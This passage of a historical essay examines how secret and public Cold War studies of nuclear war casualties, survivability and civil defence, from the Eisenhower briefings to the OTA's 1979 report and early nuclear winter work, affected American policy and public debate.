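The Defense Department was already studying these targeting questions before Eisenhower spoke, so some kind of unified plan might have emerged without the briefing. But the minutes establish that the briefing prompted this particular study, and that Eisenhower ordered it for the sake of economy. He showed restraint in the meeting but later lost control of the result. Gray had framed the choice as one between types of target, and neither option limited the number of deaths.

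### Kennedy's briefings

Kennedy first heard the subcommittee on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, with 44 people present. The staff described a Soviet surprise attack in 1963 that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans and shatter the federal government. After a month, 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. Secretary of State Dean Rusk later called the briefing "an awesome experience".

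The best-known response is Kennedy's remark to Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." It may date from this meeting. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, placed it after a briefing in the summer of 1961, but Rusk's memoir puts it shortly after the administration took office, and the journalist Richard Reeves attributes it to a briefing that September. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, recalled that a general presented the material as if to a kindergarten class, that Kennedy walked out in the middle, and that "we never had another one". The last part is wrong, because Kennedy attended the subcommittee's briefings in both 1962 and 1963. The accounts all agree that Kennedy was unhappy with what he heard, but they are not reliable on much else.

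A memorandum written at the time for Vice-President Lyndon Johnson records Kennedy's questions. Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a pre-emptive American attack would do to the Soviet Union. When he asked what would happen if the United States struck in the winter of 1962, the CIA's director replied that the attack would be much less effective because fewer missiles would be available. He also asked how long people would have to stay in shelters (about two weeks). He ordered everyone present to keep even the subject of the meeting secret.

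The American Prospect, which published this memorandum in 1994, took it as evidence that the military had presented a plan for an American first strike in 1963. The National Security Archive rejects this reading because its editors have the report's summary, which shows that the staff presented the usual scenario of a Soviet surprise attack and American retaliation. Kennedy did show interest in a first strike, but he may have asked about it because he was tempted or because he wanted to know what his generals had in mind, and the memorandum doesn't indicate which.

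His actions that summer can't be clearly attributed to the briefing. Five days later, on 25 July, he went on television to request more military money and announce a call-up of 150,000 reservists, and a shelter programme followed. The Berlin crisis explains these measures at least as well as the death tolls do. He also wanted a less rigid war plan, but that began before the briefing. Bundy had warned him on 7 July that the existing plan called for "shooting off everything we have in one shot".

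Kennedy and McNamara did resist the largest demands for missiles. They settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which was more than Eisenhower's goal of 540 but far fewer than the 2,400 that the Air Force's chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, had asked for, or the 10,000 that the head of SAC wanted. No available document shows that the July briefing decided the number.

The 1962 report, on a war that grew out of Vietnam, again found the balance in America's favour. The 1963 report did not, and its figures show why striking first was no longer attractive. The staff simulated ten wars, one started by each side in each year from 1964 to 1968. In the simulations for 1964, a Soviet first strike landed 409 weapons and killed 93 million Americans. When the United States struck first, 108 Soviet weapons got through and killed 63 million. Striking first reduced the number of weapons that landed by nearly three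 quarters but American deaths by only about a third, because the staff assumed that the Soviet Union would aim its remaining weapons at cities. About 140 million Soviets died whichever side started the war.

The figures for 1964 still put the United States ahead, with fewer dead and larger surviving forces. In 1958 the staff had treated such a lead as a favourable balance, but by 1963 they concluded only that neither side could escape very severe damage. The numbers had got worse, with the American toll for 1968 nearly equal to the Soviet one, but the staff also seem to have changed their idea of what counted as winning.

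General Leon Johnson, the new director, briefed Kennedy on 12 September 1963. Bundy had already sent the President the main conclusions and some questions to ask. According to the National Security Archive's account of the minutes, Kennedy concluded that the two powers had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that pre-emption no longer offered an advantage. Johnson thought nuclear war was now impossible if rational men governed. Rusk disagreed, saying that if each side believed the other would never use its weapons, one of them would be tempted to push too far.

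The report supported the idea of a stalemate, but Kennedy may already have held that view. His aide Theodore Sorensen wrote in 1965 that Kennedy already knew by the 1961 briefing that neither country could win a nuclear war in any rational sense. Sorensen also wrote that Kennedy was convinced by then that a first strike was no longer an option for either side. That was hardly true in 1961, so Sorensen may have attributed a later view to him. The September briefing also can't explain the treaty banning most nuclear tests, because the United States had signed it in August. Whatever Kennedy concluded about pre-emption, the SIOP still included an option for it.

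### Why every report asked for more

The documents that described these horrors also recommended more defences and more forces at the ready. In 1957 the staff called for air and missile defences, fallout shelters, better warning, protected missile sites, and bombers dispersed and kept on constant alert. In 1958 they said a missile defence was urgent and that SAC needed at least 15 minutes' warning to launch its alert force. Without it, they wrote, the balance at the end of the war could favour the Soviet Union.

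The 1963 report went furthest in its recommendations, and had the weakest argument for them. It modelled an imaginary American force with enough missiles to destroy nearly every known Soviet one, much better air defence, missile defences for 23 cities and blast shelters for 34 million people. Even though the United States struck first in this scenario, 51 million Americans died. The report also found that the Soviet Union could get round the missile defences by exploding large weapons outside the defended areas and letting fallout drift over the cities. Because the planned weapons could not reduce the damage to an acceptable level, the report concluded that the country needed offensive and defensive systems beyond those it was already pursuing, though the same results could just as well have supported the conclusion that no purchase would make such a war acceptable.

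Officers did most of this work, and some of their recommendations served the interests of the services that employed them. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the Center for Public Integrity that people used this kind of analysis to justify a massive arsenal. But the method would have pushed in that direction even if disinterested analysts had used it, because nearly any protective measure looks valuable once a study assumes that war has come. For example, in one of the 1963 fallout attacks, modest shelters and training would have saved 30 million people in the 23 cities. These measures would have saved an average of 300,000 lives a year if the annual chance of that attack was 1 per cent, but only 3,000 if it was 1 in 10,000. The staff gave no probability, so the President could not tell which benefit to expect.

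Officials outside the subcommittee sometimes pushed back. In March 1961 McNamara asked Hickey to work out how many missiles and bombers the country needed. The proposals in Hickey's final report that December included an advanced Minuteman, a new submarine missile and supersonic low-flying weapons launched from aircraft. Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, told McNamara that Hickey had exaggerated the requirements, and that programmes already under way should provide a satisfactory force by 1964. Hitch could check Hickey's analysis only because he had the skill to criticise it and was allowed to see it.

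McNamara lost patience with the subcommittee in late 1964, after a briefing on a possible crisis in Western Europe. James Goodby, a staff member, recalled half a century later that McNamara had become "visibly angry". The study implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder than McNamara had been claiming, and would probably cost the allies more. McNamara asked President Johnson to abolish the subcommittee. In his memorandum, he did not mention the briefing or its findings, and argued that other Pentagon offices now did the work better. Johnson agreed. Those offices may really have been duplicating the subcommittee's work, but if Goodby remembered correctly, it was abolished because an official disliked a finding about conventional war, after it had survived years of reporting nuclear death tolls.

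### The Gaither report

Five days before the November 1957 briefing, Eisenhower heard from a different group, the Security Resources Panel, usually called the Gaither committee after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither. The panel grew out of a dispute about shelters. The council had ordered several studies of a federal shelter programme that April, and the panel had to compare shelters with active defences, such as interceptors and missiles, as ways to protect the population. Its members came mostly from business, universities and research institutes.

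The panel went well beyond its assignment. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 7 November, its recommendations included making SAC less vulnerable to bombers and missiles, increasing offensive power, enlarging the forces for limited wars, developing a missile defence, building fallout shelters across the nation and reorganising the Defense Department. Its central finding was that a surprise attack might catch SAC's bombers on the ground. Robert Sprague, who directed the panel by then, saved the details for a smaller meeting in the President's office. He said there that on a recent day when SAC was not on alert, relatively few of its planes could have taken off within the likely warning time.

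The panel warned that Soviet missiles might pose this threat as early as 1959. It estimated that its programme would cost roughly 44 billion dollars over five years, more than half of it for shelters, at a time when the defence budget had a ceiling of 38 billion a year. The subcommittee had estimated how many people would die, but its reports to the president contained no comparable date or cost.

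Eisenhower called the report a marvellous piece of work but resisted much of it. He asked how much of the national product Americans could be expected to give up, and whether the panel wanted to bring back economic controls. He said that if those present were in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on their people. John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, thought that if the United States built a large shelter programme, it would lose its European allies, who could not afford one. He also feared that military spending would leave too little money for the economic and political struggle actually under way. Even John McCloy, one of the panel's advisers, had reservations about shelters.

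Eisenhower said that the government must neither panic nor grow complacent, and the National Security Council sent the recommendations to the departments for comment. The council's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* says that there were 26 recommendations and that the report went out under special precautions to officials who needed to know. It still circulated much more widely than the subcommittee's report that month, of which the staff made two copies, both for the council's files.

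At the end of the meeting on 7 November, Eisenhower remarked that it would be interesting to see how long the morning's discussion stayed secret. About six weeks later, on 20 December, the *Washington Post* published an account of the report that portrayed the country as facing the gravest danger in its history. Senators asked Eisenhower to release the text, but he refused.

The report then became part of the argument over the missile gap. Its warning about 1959 carried the authority of a presidential panel and appeared to confirm that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The Office of the Historian lists a six-page letter on the supposed gap that Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary, sent Eisenhower the following August. By 1960 the gap was a leading theme of the Democrats' election campaign. The controversy began before the leak, and the CIA traced it to the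 Soviet launches of 1957, but the leak gave people who were already alarmed an official source to cite.

### What the leak can and cannot explain

Eisenhower responded to the two reports in much the same way. He questioned the presenters, thanked them and did not let either report rush him into action. The subcommittee's findings were, if anything, grimmer, with up to half of all Americans killed. But only the Gaither report caused a public stir, because hardly anybody outside the government knew the other existed. This fits Kuran and Sunstein's account of cascades, which predicts that publicity matters more than content.

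The comparison rests on only one pair of reports, though, and the timing undermines it. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October and a second satellite on 3 November. On 7 November, Eisenhower told the council he had just received information that fear had spread through the population. He even thought Sputnik might have been helpful. Newspaper readers in December were therefore already frightened when they first read about the panel, and there is no way to know how they would have reacted to the same story a year earlier.

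The reports also differed in ways unrelated to secrecy. The panel's findings included a near date and a price, which made them easier to use in a budget fight than a war game set in 1960. Leaks are also not random, because people usually leak a document when they expect it to help their side. The studies that become public therefore tend to be the ones most likely to cause trouble.

A smaller leak came four years later, when *Look* magazine published an article by Fletcher Knebel on 21 November 1961 that mentioned Kennedy's July briefing. Bundy wrote the President a point-by-point rebuttal. Attendance at the next briefing fell from 44 to 11, probably because of the leak, according to the National Security Archive. The documents record no public outcry comparable to that of 1957. However, Knebel had revealed much less, and belief in the missile gap had collapsed by then, so the episode can't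 show that leaks are harmless. It does suggest that a leak causes an outcry only when the public is already afraid.

Keeping studies secret caused its own problems. The 1959 targeting study, one of the most closely held, helped produce a war plan that Kistiakowsky and others thought grossly excessive, and its secrecy shut out people who might have said so earlier. Secrecy also made the mistaken belief in a missile gap harder to correct. Secret satellite photographs began to undermine it after August 1960, but Gilpatric did not announce that American forces were vastly superior until the autumn of 1961, after the candidates had fought an election over the gap.

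## Did studies showing that nuclear war could be survived calm the debate?

In 1958 the staff of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee judged that the United States would probably survive a nuclear war as a nation, but they were writing for a small circle of officials. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, reached a similar view that year. Kahn, a physicist, wanted the public to hear it. He gave 12 hours of lectures at Princeton in 1959 and turned them into a book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which sold 30,000 copies.

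### A limited catastrophe

RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) gives two reasons for studying shelters and recovery. Such measures might reduce the harm from an attack and, if the United States won the war, give the nation a reasonable chance of surviving. They might also increase American "freedom of action" in peacetime foreign policy. Critics later cited much the same effect as an objection to them.

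Kahn's *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) presented the findings to a wider audience. He wrote that most people thought an all-out war would annihilate both sides, or at least put the survival of civilisation in doubt. He argued that it would be a "limited catastrophe", though in some ways an unprecedented one, and that the limits might depend sharply on how the country had prepared. He claimed that for the next ten or fifteen years, and perhaps for much longer, feasible military and civilian defences could come close to preserving "a reasonable semblance of our prewar society", but the United States did not have those defences.

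*On Thermonuclear War* contains a table of what Kahn called tragic but distinguishable postwar states:

| American deaths | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn wanted planners to see that 20 million deaths and 40 million were different outcomes, and that the difference was worth paying for. He also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answered that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives.

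Every row in the right-hand column works out at roughly half a year of recovery per million dead, which looks more like a rule of thumb than seven separate calculations. The bottom row is especially hard to take seriously as a forecast, because it would have left only about 20 million people alive in a country of about 180 million.

In the more detailed work behind the table, Kahn's group supposed that an attack destroyed the 53 largest metropolitan areas and asked how fast the rest of the country could rebuild them. The answer depended on seven assumptions, which Kahn himself labelled optimistic. They included a favourable political environment, an economy that kept its momentum, survivors who kept their habits of work and thrift, and radiation standards loose enough for people to get on with life. The last assumption was that whatever the analysts had left out was unimportant.

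Each of these is possible, but the forecast needs all of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all seven held would be

$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the real assumptions are surely connected, since a government that failed at one task would probably fail at others. Still, a conclusion can be probably false even when each assumption behind it looks reasonable.

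Kahn also argued from history. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, summarises his comparison with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the Germans occupied an area with about 40 per cent of the country's population and industry. The Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth and rebuilt in six years. The economist Jack Hirshleifer also saw no historical grounds for pessimism about eventual recovery, though in *Economic Recovery* (1965) he expected a period of privation first. But a nuclear attack would take a few hours and leave fallout on farmland, whereas the Soviet Union lost its cities over months and years, kept an unoccupied interior with a working government, and had allies sending supplies.

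Kahn was fairly open about how little he knew. He wrote that nobody could really predict the results of an attack mathematically, and that he used numbers because they were the only way to communicate even intuitive notions with any accuracy. Kaplan and Garrick later defended numerical probabilities on similar grounds. But people remembered Kahn's table rather than the hedges in his text.

Kahn was also much more pessimistic about the likelihood of nuclear war than about its severity. According to Wohlstetter, he feared a cataclysm by 2000, and perhaps as early as 1965, unless people thought more clearly. He argued that a sane leader might decide that war was the least bad option. A reader who accepted the whole book would have concluded, like the officials in the invented shelter example, that nuclear war was less terrible but more likely than most people thought.

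### How reviewers and officials took it

Few critics of Kahn's book seem to have found it soothing. James Newman, reviewing it in *Scientific American*, doubted that Kahn existed and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*. Five years after its publication, a writer in The New York Review of Books described it as cold-minded and, to most readers, cold-blooded, and compared Kahn's public image to Dr Strangelove, the mad adviser in Stanley Kubrick's film. The American Conservative describes him as a household name who faced merciless criticism and satire.

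Newman's objection was moral, so better arithmetic would not have answered it. He was frightened by the kind of person who could write the book. Kahn also had defenders, and a short account by the Hoover Institution credits him with showing that disasters come in different sizes and that civil defence could cut casualties "by orders of magnitude". Even the RAND study's summary does not claim reductions that large, and official estimates from the 1970s generally gave much smaller ones.

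Officials were less shocked. In March 1958, months before RAND published its study, an interdepartmental committee told the National Security Council that the country needed fallout shelters to keep casualties low enough for the nation to survive. The committee thus accepted Kahn's main premise before his book existed, but it worried about how the public would react. The *Memorandum Prepared for the National Security Council* says that building the shelters must avoid, so far as possible, adverse psychological effects at home and among allies.

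But they balked at the cost. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed starting with a programme of around 500 million dollars, a small fraction of what the Gaither committee wanted for shelters. The Eisenhower administration paid for research, public information and prototypes but declined to build shelters for the nation. Officials still respected Kahn's work. After he left RAND and helped to found the Hudson Institute, the federal Office of Civil Defense hired the institute to study the office's future. Kahn co-wrote the resulting report, *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965).

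### Kennedy's shelters

Kennedy asked for shelters in his Berlin broadcast of 25 July 1961, requesting 207 million dollars for civil defence, which Congress granted almost at once. Real Time 1960s' *President Kennedy's Civil Defense Goals Announced* describes the immediate plan, which was to shelter a quarter of the population in the basements and inner corridors of existing buildings in the main target areas. The shelters would have first-aid kits, radiation meters, two weeks of water and five days of "austerity rations". A week earlier, the subcommittee's staff had told Kennedy that people would have to stay in shelters for about two weeks.

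By October Kennedy wanted fallout protection for everybody. In a letter to the state governors' civil defence committee, reproduced in *JFK Recommends Fallout Protection for Every American* (2019), he wrote that fallout could cause most of the casualties in an attack on an unprotected population, and that protection was "within reach of an informed America willing to face the facts and act".

Research in the late 1950s had found that ordinary buildings could block a good deal of fallout at low cost, which is why Kennedy chose to mark and stock basements instead of digging blast shelters. He did so in 1961 because of the Berlin crisis. Nothing in the record suggests that he had become less afraid of war.

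The public argument that followed was heated. Clergymen debated in print whether a family could shoot neighbours who tried to force their way into its shelter. In December the government issued a booklet on fallout protection that was much franker about the dangers than its early-1950s predecessor. By then the crisis was easing. Kennedy asked for almost $700 million for civil defence in fiscal year 1963, and Congress gave him less than a fifth of it.

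The analysis continued after the funding stopped. In a November 1963 paper, the Department of Defense (1963) said it had war-gamed many possible attacks over the previous two years, and it still wanted fallout shelters to limit damage and speed recovery. Congress was not persuaded. According to a White House memorandum, *U.S. Civil Defense Policy*, civil defence cost about $70 million a year by 1976 and amounted to peacetime planning for a rush of activity in a crisis.

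Civil defence spending followed the crisis, falling even while the evidence that it could save lives held up. *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1985), a history written for the federal emergency agency, attributes the programme's rises and falls to international crises, the quality of its leaders, support in Congress, the president's interest and defence policy. Studies are not on the list, though they could have worked through any of these factors. In *Limited Nuclear War*, published in Scientific American in 1976, the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel thought that Americans in 1961 and 1962 would have accepted the expense and inconvenience of a major shelter programme only if the government exaggerated the probability of war. On their account, people would not act on a claim that they could survive unless they were also frightened into thinking war was likely.

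### How many people would a limited war kill?

Drell and von Hippel's article was about a newer kind of reassurance. By the 1970s most American officials accepted that an all-out exchange would destroy both countries. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense under Presidents Nixon and Ford, wanted the option of answering a small Soviet attack with selected strikes, particularly on military targets. He argued that such strikes were less likely to grow into a general war, and that having the option would make American threats more credible.

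All of this depended on a limited war killing few civilians. In March 1974 Schlesinger told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that a strike on American forces might kill "hundreds of thousands", compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Senator Clifford Case asked how he knew. Schlesinger came back in September with computer calculations. By these estimates, a Soviet attack with a one-megaton warhead on each of the 1,054 American missile silos would kill about 800,000 civilians, if extensive civil defence was available and people used it.

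Some senators were still doubtful, and Congress asked its new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the figures. In February 1975, the OTA's expert panel, which included Drell, reported that the figures were "substantially too low". The Pentagon had paid too little attention to later deaths, and it had assumed an attack of one warhead per silo, which a country trying to destroy as many missiles as possible would evidently not choose. The panel therefore asked for estimates of the military damage as well as the deaths.

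Most of the deaths would come from fallout, so the result depended on several assumptions about the bombs, the weather and the population:

- **Height of explosion.** Bursts at ground level throw up contaminated soil. In the Pentagon's own calculations they could cause four times as many fallout deaths as bursts in the air, and would destroy silos about equally well.
- **Wind.** One attack caused three times as many casualties with typical March winds as with typical June winds.
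- **Shelter.** The analysts supposed that about 60 per cent of people would reach the best shelter in their area and that everyone would stay inside for 30 days. Halving the protection raised deaths by more than half.

The shelter assumption was particularly generous. Official shelters had to have a protection factor of at least 50, meaning that no more than one fiftieth of the radiation gets through. The above-ground part of a one-storey house has a factor of about 3. People would also need food, water and someone to tell them when to come out, because fallout stays dangerous for a long time. Of the dose that builds up from ten hours after an explosion, 40 per cent is still to come after four days and a quarter after 40 days. A 1962 federal guide had calculated that running shelters well would require training about a fifth of all adults. The government never carried out that plan.

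In July 1975 the Pentagon's analysts redid their calculations with heavier attacks and ground bursts. They also cut the protection factors by a quarter for at least the first of these attacks.

| Attack | Warheads on each silo | American deaths | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1974 estimate | One of 1 megaton | 0.8 million | No estimate |
| July 1975, lighter | Two of 0.55 megatons | 5.6 million | 42% |
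| July 1975, heavier | Two of 3 megatons | 18.3 million | 80% |
| July 1975, with bomber and submarine bases | Two of 1 megaton | 16.3 million | 57% |

The first two rows are the most damaging to Schlesinger's case. The total explosive power on each silo rose only from 1 megaton to 1.1, but the death toll rose sevenfold, so most of the increase must have come from the other assumptions. Even after the heaviest attack, more than 200 American missiles and the submarines at sea would have survived.

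Drell and von Hippel concluded that any militarily useful attack would kill millions of people. They were not neutral, since they opposed the accurate new missiles that Schlesinger wanted and each had worked on one of the critiques. But the revised death tolls came from the same department as the original one, so the increase is hard to attribute to the critics' politics. A defender of limited options could still reply that a strike on a single remote air base would kill far fewer people. Drell and von Hippel accepted that such strikes were possible, but pointed out that the United States could already carry them out with its existing weapons.

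Schlesinger's low estimate had reduced alarm about one kind of war while helping to justify new weapons and more civil defence. The correction made the same war look worse and gave critics an argument for arms restraint. The correction happened because a senator asked for the method, the Pentagon released it, and Congress had its own experts to read it. McNamara's comptroller had caught exaggerated missile requirements in much the same way in 1961, but privately.

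Policy changed much less than the estimates did. Money for accurate missiles stayed in the budget. The White House memorandum of 1976 treated flexible nuclear response as settled strategy and cited it as one reason to review civil defence. In October 1978 Congress ordered a study of civil defence around the missile bases and other likely first targets, and the System Planning Corporation carried it out. A government that expects fallout from a limited war to kill millions of people can abandon plans for limited war or build shelters downwind of the silos.

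### The Office of Technology Assessment's answer

The 1975 panel had recommended a fuller study, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for one, and the OTA published *The Effects of Nuclear War* in May 1979. Its summary begins with the finding that the effects nobody can calculate are at least as important as those that analysts try to calculate, which undercuts casualty tables in general. Military planners count deaths from blast but leave out deaths from fire, because fires depend on the weather. This makes sense when planners need to be sure of destroying a target, but it underestimates how many people would die.

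The OTA's staff examined four cases, from a single bomb on Detroit or Leningrad to an attack with most of a superpower's arsenal. Attacks on a single city would kill between 220,000 and 2.5 million people, depending on the weapons and conditions. In another case, ten Soviet missiles aimed at American oil refineries would destroy 64 per cent of the country's refining capacity and kill about 5 million people, although the attack did not target them. A full attack on missile silos and bomber and submarine bases might kill as many as 20 million. The staff conceded that this "might be endurable", since nations had survived wars and epidemics on that scale.

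An appendix collected the government's own estimates and showed that an official could get a much higher or lower death toll by changing the assumed level of shelter. For that same attack on American nuclear forces, the version reproduced by Atomic Archive gives deaths of less than 1 per cent of the population if everyone had a protection factor of at least 25, and 11 per cent if everyone had a factor of 3.

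The OTA disagreed with Kahn most clearly about what would happen after the attack. It expected conditions to get worse before they got better. Survivors would live for a time on stocks left over from before the war, and would have to get production going again before the stocks ran out. If they failed, the later damage could be as bad as the damage from the bombs. In its chapter on a large Soviet attack, also at Atomic Archive, the OTA grants that even a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances, but doubts whether they could organise themselves. In another passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, it says the speed of recovery seems "beyond calculation", whereas Kahn had estimated how many years recovery would take.

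The OTA agreed that effective shelter or evacuation could save lives, but doubted that a civil defence programme would necessarily work, because success depended on supplies, on what the enemy chose to hit and on "sheer luck". It also thought that uncertainty probably helped to deter attack, since no government could confidently predict the outcome of even a limited strike.

The OTA's careful study supported neither extreme. It reported that 20 million deaths might be endurable, contrary to the view that any nuclear war would end civilisation. It also reported that nobody could know what a limited war would do, which weakened the case for treating one as a usable option. The part that reached the most people was a short story the OTA had commissioned about refugees and shortages in Charlottesville, Virginia, after a nuclear war, which became popular separately from the report.

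### The civil defence gap

While American analysts argued about American casualties, others worried that the Soviet Union had found a way to reduce its own. The CIA had been describing Soviet shelters and evacuation plans for years, in reports such as *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969). In the mid-1970s, supporters of a larger American effort began warning of a civil defence gap. They argued that if the Soviet Union could empty its cities in a crisis and then absorb American retaliation, the United States would no longer deter it.

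In February 1976, a panel of the House Armed Services Committee held hearings on civil defence. In November, the Joint Committee on Defense Production heard from T. K. Jones of the aircraft company Boeing, which had tested ways to protect machine tools from blast by packing them and burying them under soil. Jones argued that the Soviet Union could recover from a nuclear war within two to four years if it used such simple methods and dispersed its people.

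Drell and von Hippel agreed that the Soviet Union had written more about civil defence than the United States and had probably spent much more on it. But they found no sign of full-scale rehearsals. Moving tens of millions of people out of cities would be very hard to hide, and emigrants would have talked about it. In the chapter at Atomic Archive, the OTA called the whole subject "a large question mark". In a joint assessment in 1978, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet programme was real and could save many lives if there was enough warning. They did not believe it would embolden Soviet leaders to take a greater risk of nuclear attack on their country.

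As with the missile gap, Americans credited the Soviet Union with capabilities that it had mostly on paper. Jones mistakenly assumed that Soviet citizens would follow their manuals in an emergency, much as Schlesinger had mistakenly assumed that Americans would reach shelters they didn't have.

Jones joined the Pentagon under President Reagan, and in January 1982 the *Los Angeles Times* published Robert Scheer's interview with him. Jones now applied his argument to Americans, saying they could dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said.

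Jones's claim had some basis in physics, because about two feet of earth does meet the official standard for fallout protection. That much earth would not give people food or clean water, or improve the conditions they faced when they came out. Few people argued with Jones about protection factors, though. Newspapers ridiculed him, a Senate subcommittee called him to explain himself, and Scheer used the remark about shovels for the title of a book on the administration's attitude to nuclear war. Critics thought the remark showed that officials were getting ready to fight, so many listeners came away from a reassuring claim about the severity of nuclear war more worried that one would happen.

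The movement to freeze nuclear arsenals was already growing in 1981, so little of it can be attributed to the interview. But the interview didn't help the administration. That spring Reagan proposed a seven-year civil defence programme costing about 4.2 billion dollars, built around evacuating cities in a crisis. Congress never funded it on that scale.

### Does calling a war survivable make it more likely?

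What people feared in Jones's remark can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Studies persuade leaders that their country would survive a nuclear war.
2. Leaders who believe this run greater risks of war.
3. Their opponents do not become cautious enough to cancel out those risks.
4. The added danger outweighs the lives that preparation would save.

There is little evidence that studies persuaded leaders they would survive an all-out war. When Eisenhower heard that national survival was "highly probable", he complained about overkill. Kennedy came to speak of a stalemate. The evidence is stronger for limited war, which Schlesinger did believe would leave the country largely intact.

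Supporters and critics of civil defence agreed to a surprising extent on whether believing that a nuclear war can be survived makes leaders bolder. RAND's "freedom of action" meant being able to take a firmer line in a crisis. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) describes a kind of deterrence that uses the threat of nuclear attack to prevent very provocative acts short of an attack on the United States, such as an invasion of Western Europe. An enemy will believe that threat only if he thinks the country making it expects to survive. Kahn warned against using such threats to deter minor provocations, writing that "if credible, the threat is too dangerous to be lived with", and recommended conventional forces instead.

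What leaders have done is harder to establish. The documents on Eisenhower's and Kennedy's briefings don't describe anyone taking a bigger gamble because of a shelter study. The intelligence agencies' view of Soviet leaders in 1978 also counts against the premise, though they were judging a programme they considered imperfect. Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population without becoming reckless, but it had no nuclear weapons.

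The main disagreement was about how the opponent would respond. Supporters of civil defence expected the other side to back down. In its budget request for 1983, the federal emergency agency argued that civil defence would reduce the Soviet Union's ability to coerce the United States in a crisis. Opponents replied that evacuating cities looks like preparing for an attack, and might tempt a frightened enemy to strike before the evacuation was complete. Eisenhower's planning staff had worried in 1957 that even a programme of public discussion might look that way. Drell and von Hippel similarly argued that accurate missiles could push each side to fire early to avoid losing its own.

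American civil defence never became large enough to test this, so the nearest evidence is how Americans reacted to the Soviet programme. Supporters of a stronger defence cited Soviet shelters as a reason to build more American ones, and some doubted that the existing American arsenal could still deter. Nobody in Washington proposed giving way to the Soviet Union because its citizens had better shelters. This reaction fits the critics' prediction better than the supporters', though neither side was having to decide quickly in a crisis.

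How much extra danger would cancel the benefit is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that preparation cuts the deaths in a war from $D$ to $D'$ but multiplies the chance of war by $k$. Expected deaths fall only if

$$k < \frac{D}{D'}$$

In the more pessimistic estimates in the appendix at Atomic Archive, a large Soviet attack kills 59 to 77 per cent of Americans if they stay in place, and 32 to 43 per cent if many have left the cities. Evacuation cuts deaths by a factor of about 1.8, so evacuation plans would save lives on balance unless they raised the chance of war by more than about 80 per cent, for example from 1 per cent a year to more than 1.8 per cent.

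That is a strong point for preparation, since evacuation plans alone seem unlikely to come close to doubling the risk of war. But the calculation makes the plans look better than they are. It assumes that there is time to evacuate and that people who escape the bombs survive the winter, and it leaves out deaths in other countries, which would rise with every extra war. The supporters' claim that preparation saves lives therefore rests on models with optimistic assumptions, and their claim that it strengthens deterrence has even less evidence behind it.

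Brian Martin, an Australian scientist active in the peace movement, attacked the opposite exaggeration. In February 1982 *The New Yorker* had serialised Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which warned that nuclear war could destroy humanity. Martin's article *Critique of Nuclear Extinction*, in the *Journal of Peace Research* that year, found little scientific basis for the belief. He estimated that a major war might directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mostly in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and China, at a time when the world had about 4.5 billion. Famine and disease might add several hundred million more. (He was writing before the research on nuclear winter reopened the question.)

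Martin thought that the exaggeration was politically harmful. If everybody is going to die, nobody needs to plan for the aftermath or think about which institutions make war possible, and people have an excuse to do nothing. Activists who exaggerate to shock others into acting may therefore persuade them that action is pointless.

He was largely reasoning about motives and offered no survey evidence, but others had noticed something similar. Eisenhower's 1956 panel described Americans who were sure that nothing useful could be done. A Soviet text in the same collection of documents as the 1969 CIA report claims that American civil defence could not find enough staff because the horrors of nuclear war had frightened the population, and that fear had therefore come back "like a boomerang" on those who spread it. This was propaganda, but it came from people who were trying to recruit civil defence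 workers themselves.

In June 1982, a few months after Schell's essays appeared, hundreds of thousands of people, and by some counts a million, marched in New York for disarmament. Fear of extinction evidently didn't paralyse them, which is a problem for Martin's argument, though it may have paralysed others who stayed at home. Martin wanted peace groups to make their own plans for living through a nuclear war and its political aftermath. He agreed with Kahn that most of the world's people could survive one, but he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while Kahn hoped to make the threat of using them credible.

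## Did the nuclear winter findings restrain nuclear policy?

When Brian Martin dismissed the idea of human extinction in early 1982, hardly anyone had worked out how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks made the first quantitative estimate that year. According to Physics Today, they calculated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a nuclear war burned a million square kilometres of forest, and suggested that cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. Crutzen had been writing for a special issue of the environmental journal *Ambio* on the effects of nuclear war. In *Nuclear Winter*, Martin (1988) traces that issue to the revival of the peace movement, so public alarm about nuclear war helped produce the science, and the science also fed that alarm.

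### From burning cities to failed harvests

The theory of nuclear winter has six steps:

1. Explosions over cities set fire to buildings, fuel and plastics.
2. The fires give off smoke full of soot, which absorbs sunlight.
3. Hot air carries the soot upwards. If it reaches the stratosphere, rain can't wash it out, and sunlight heats it and lifts it higher.
4. Winds spread the soot around the hemisphere, and less light reaches the ground.
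5. The land cools quickly and the oceans much more slowly.
6. Crops fail in the cold and dark, and people starve in countries that no bomb has hit.

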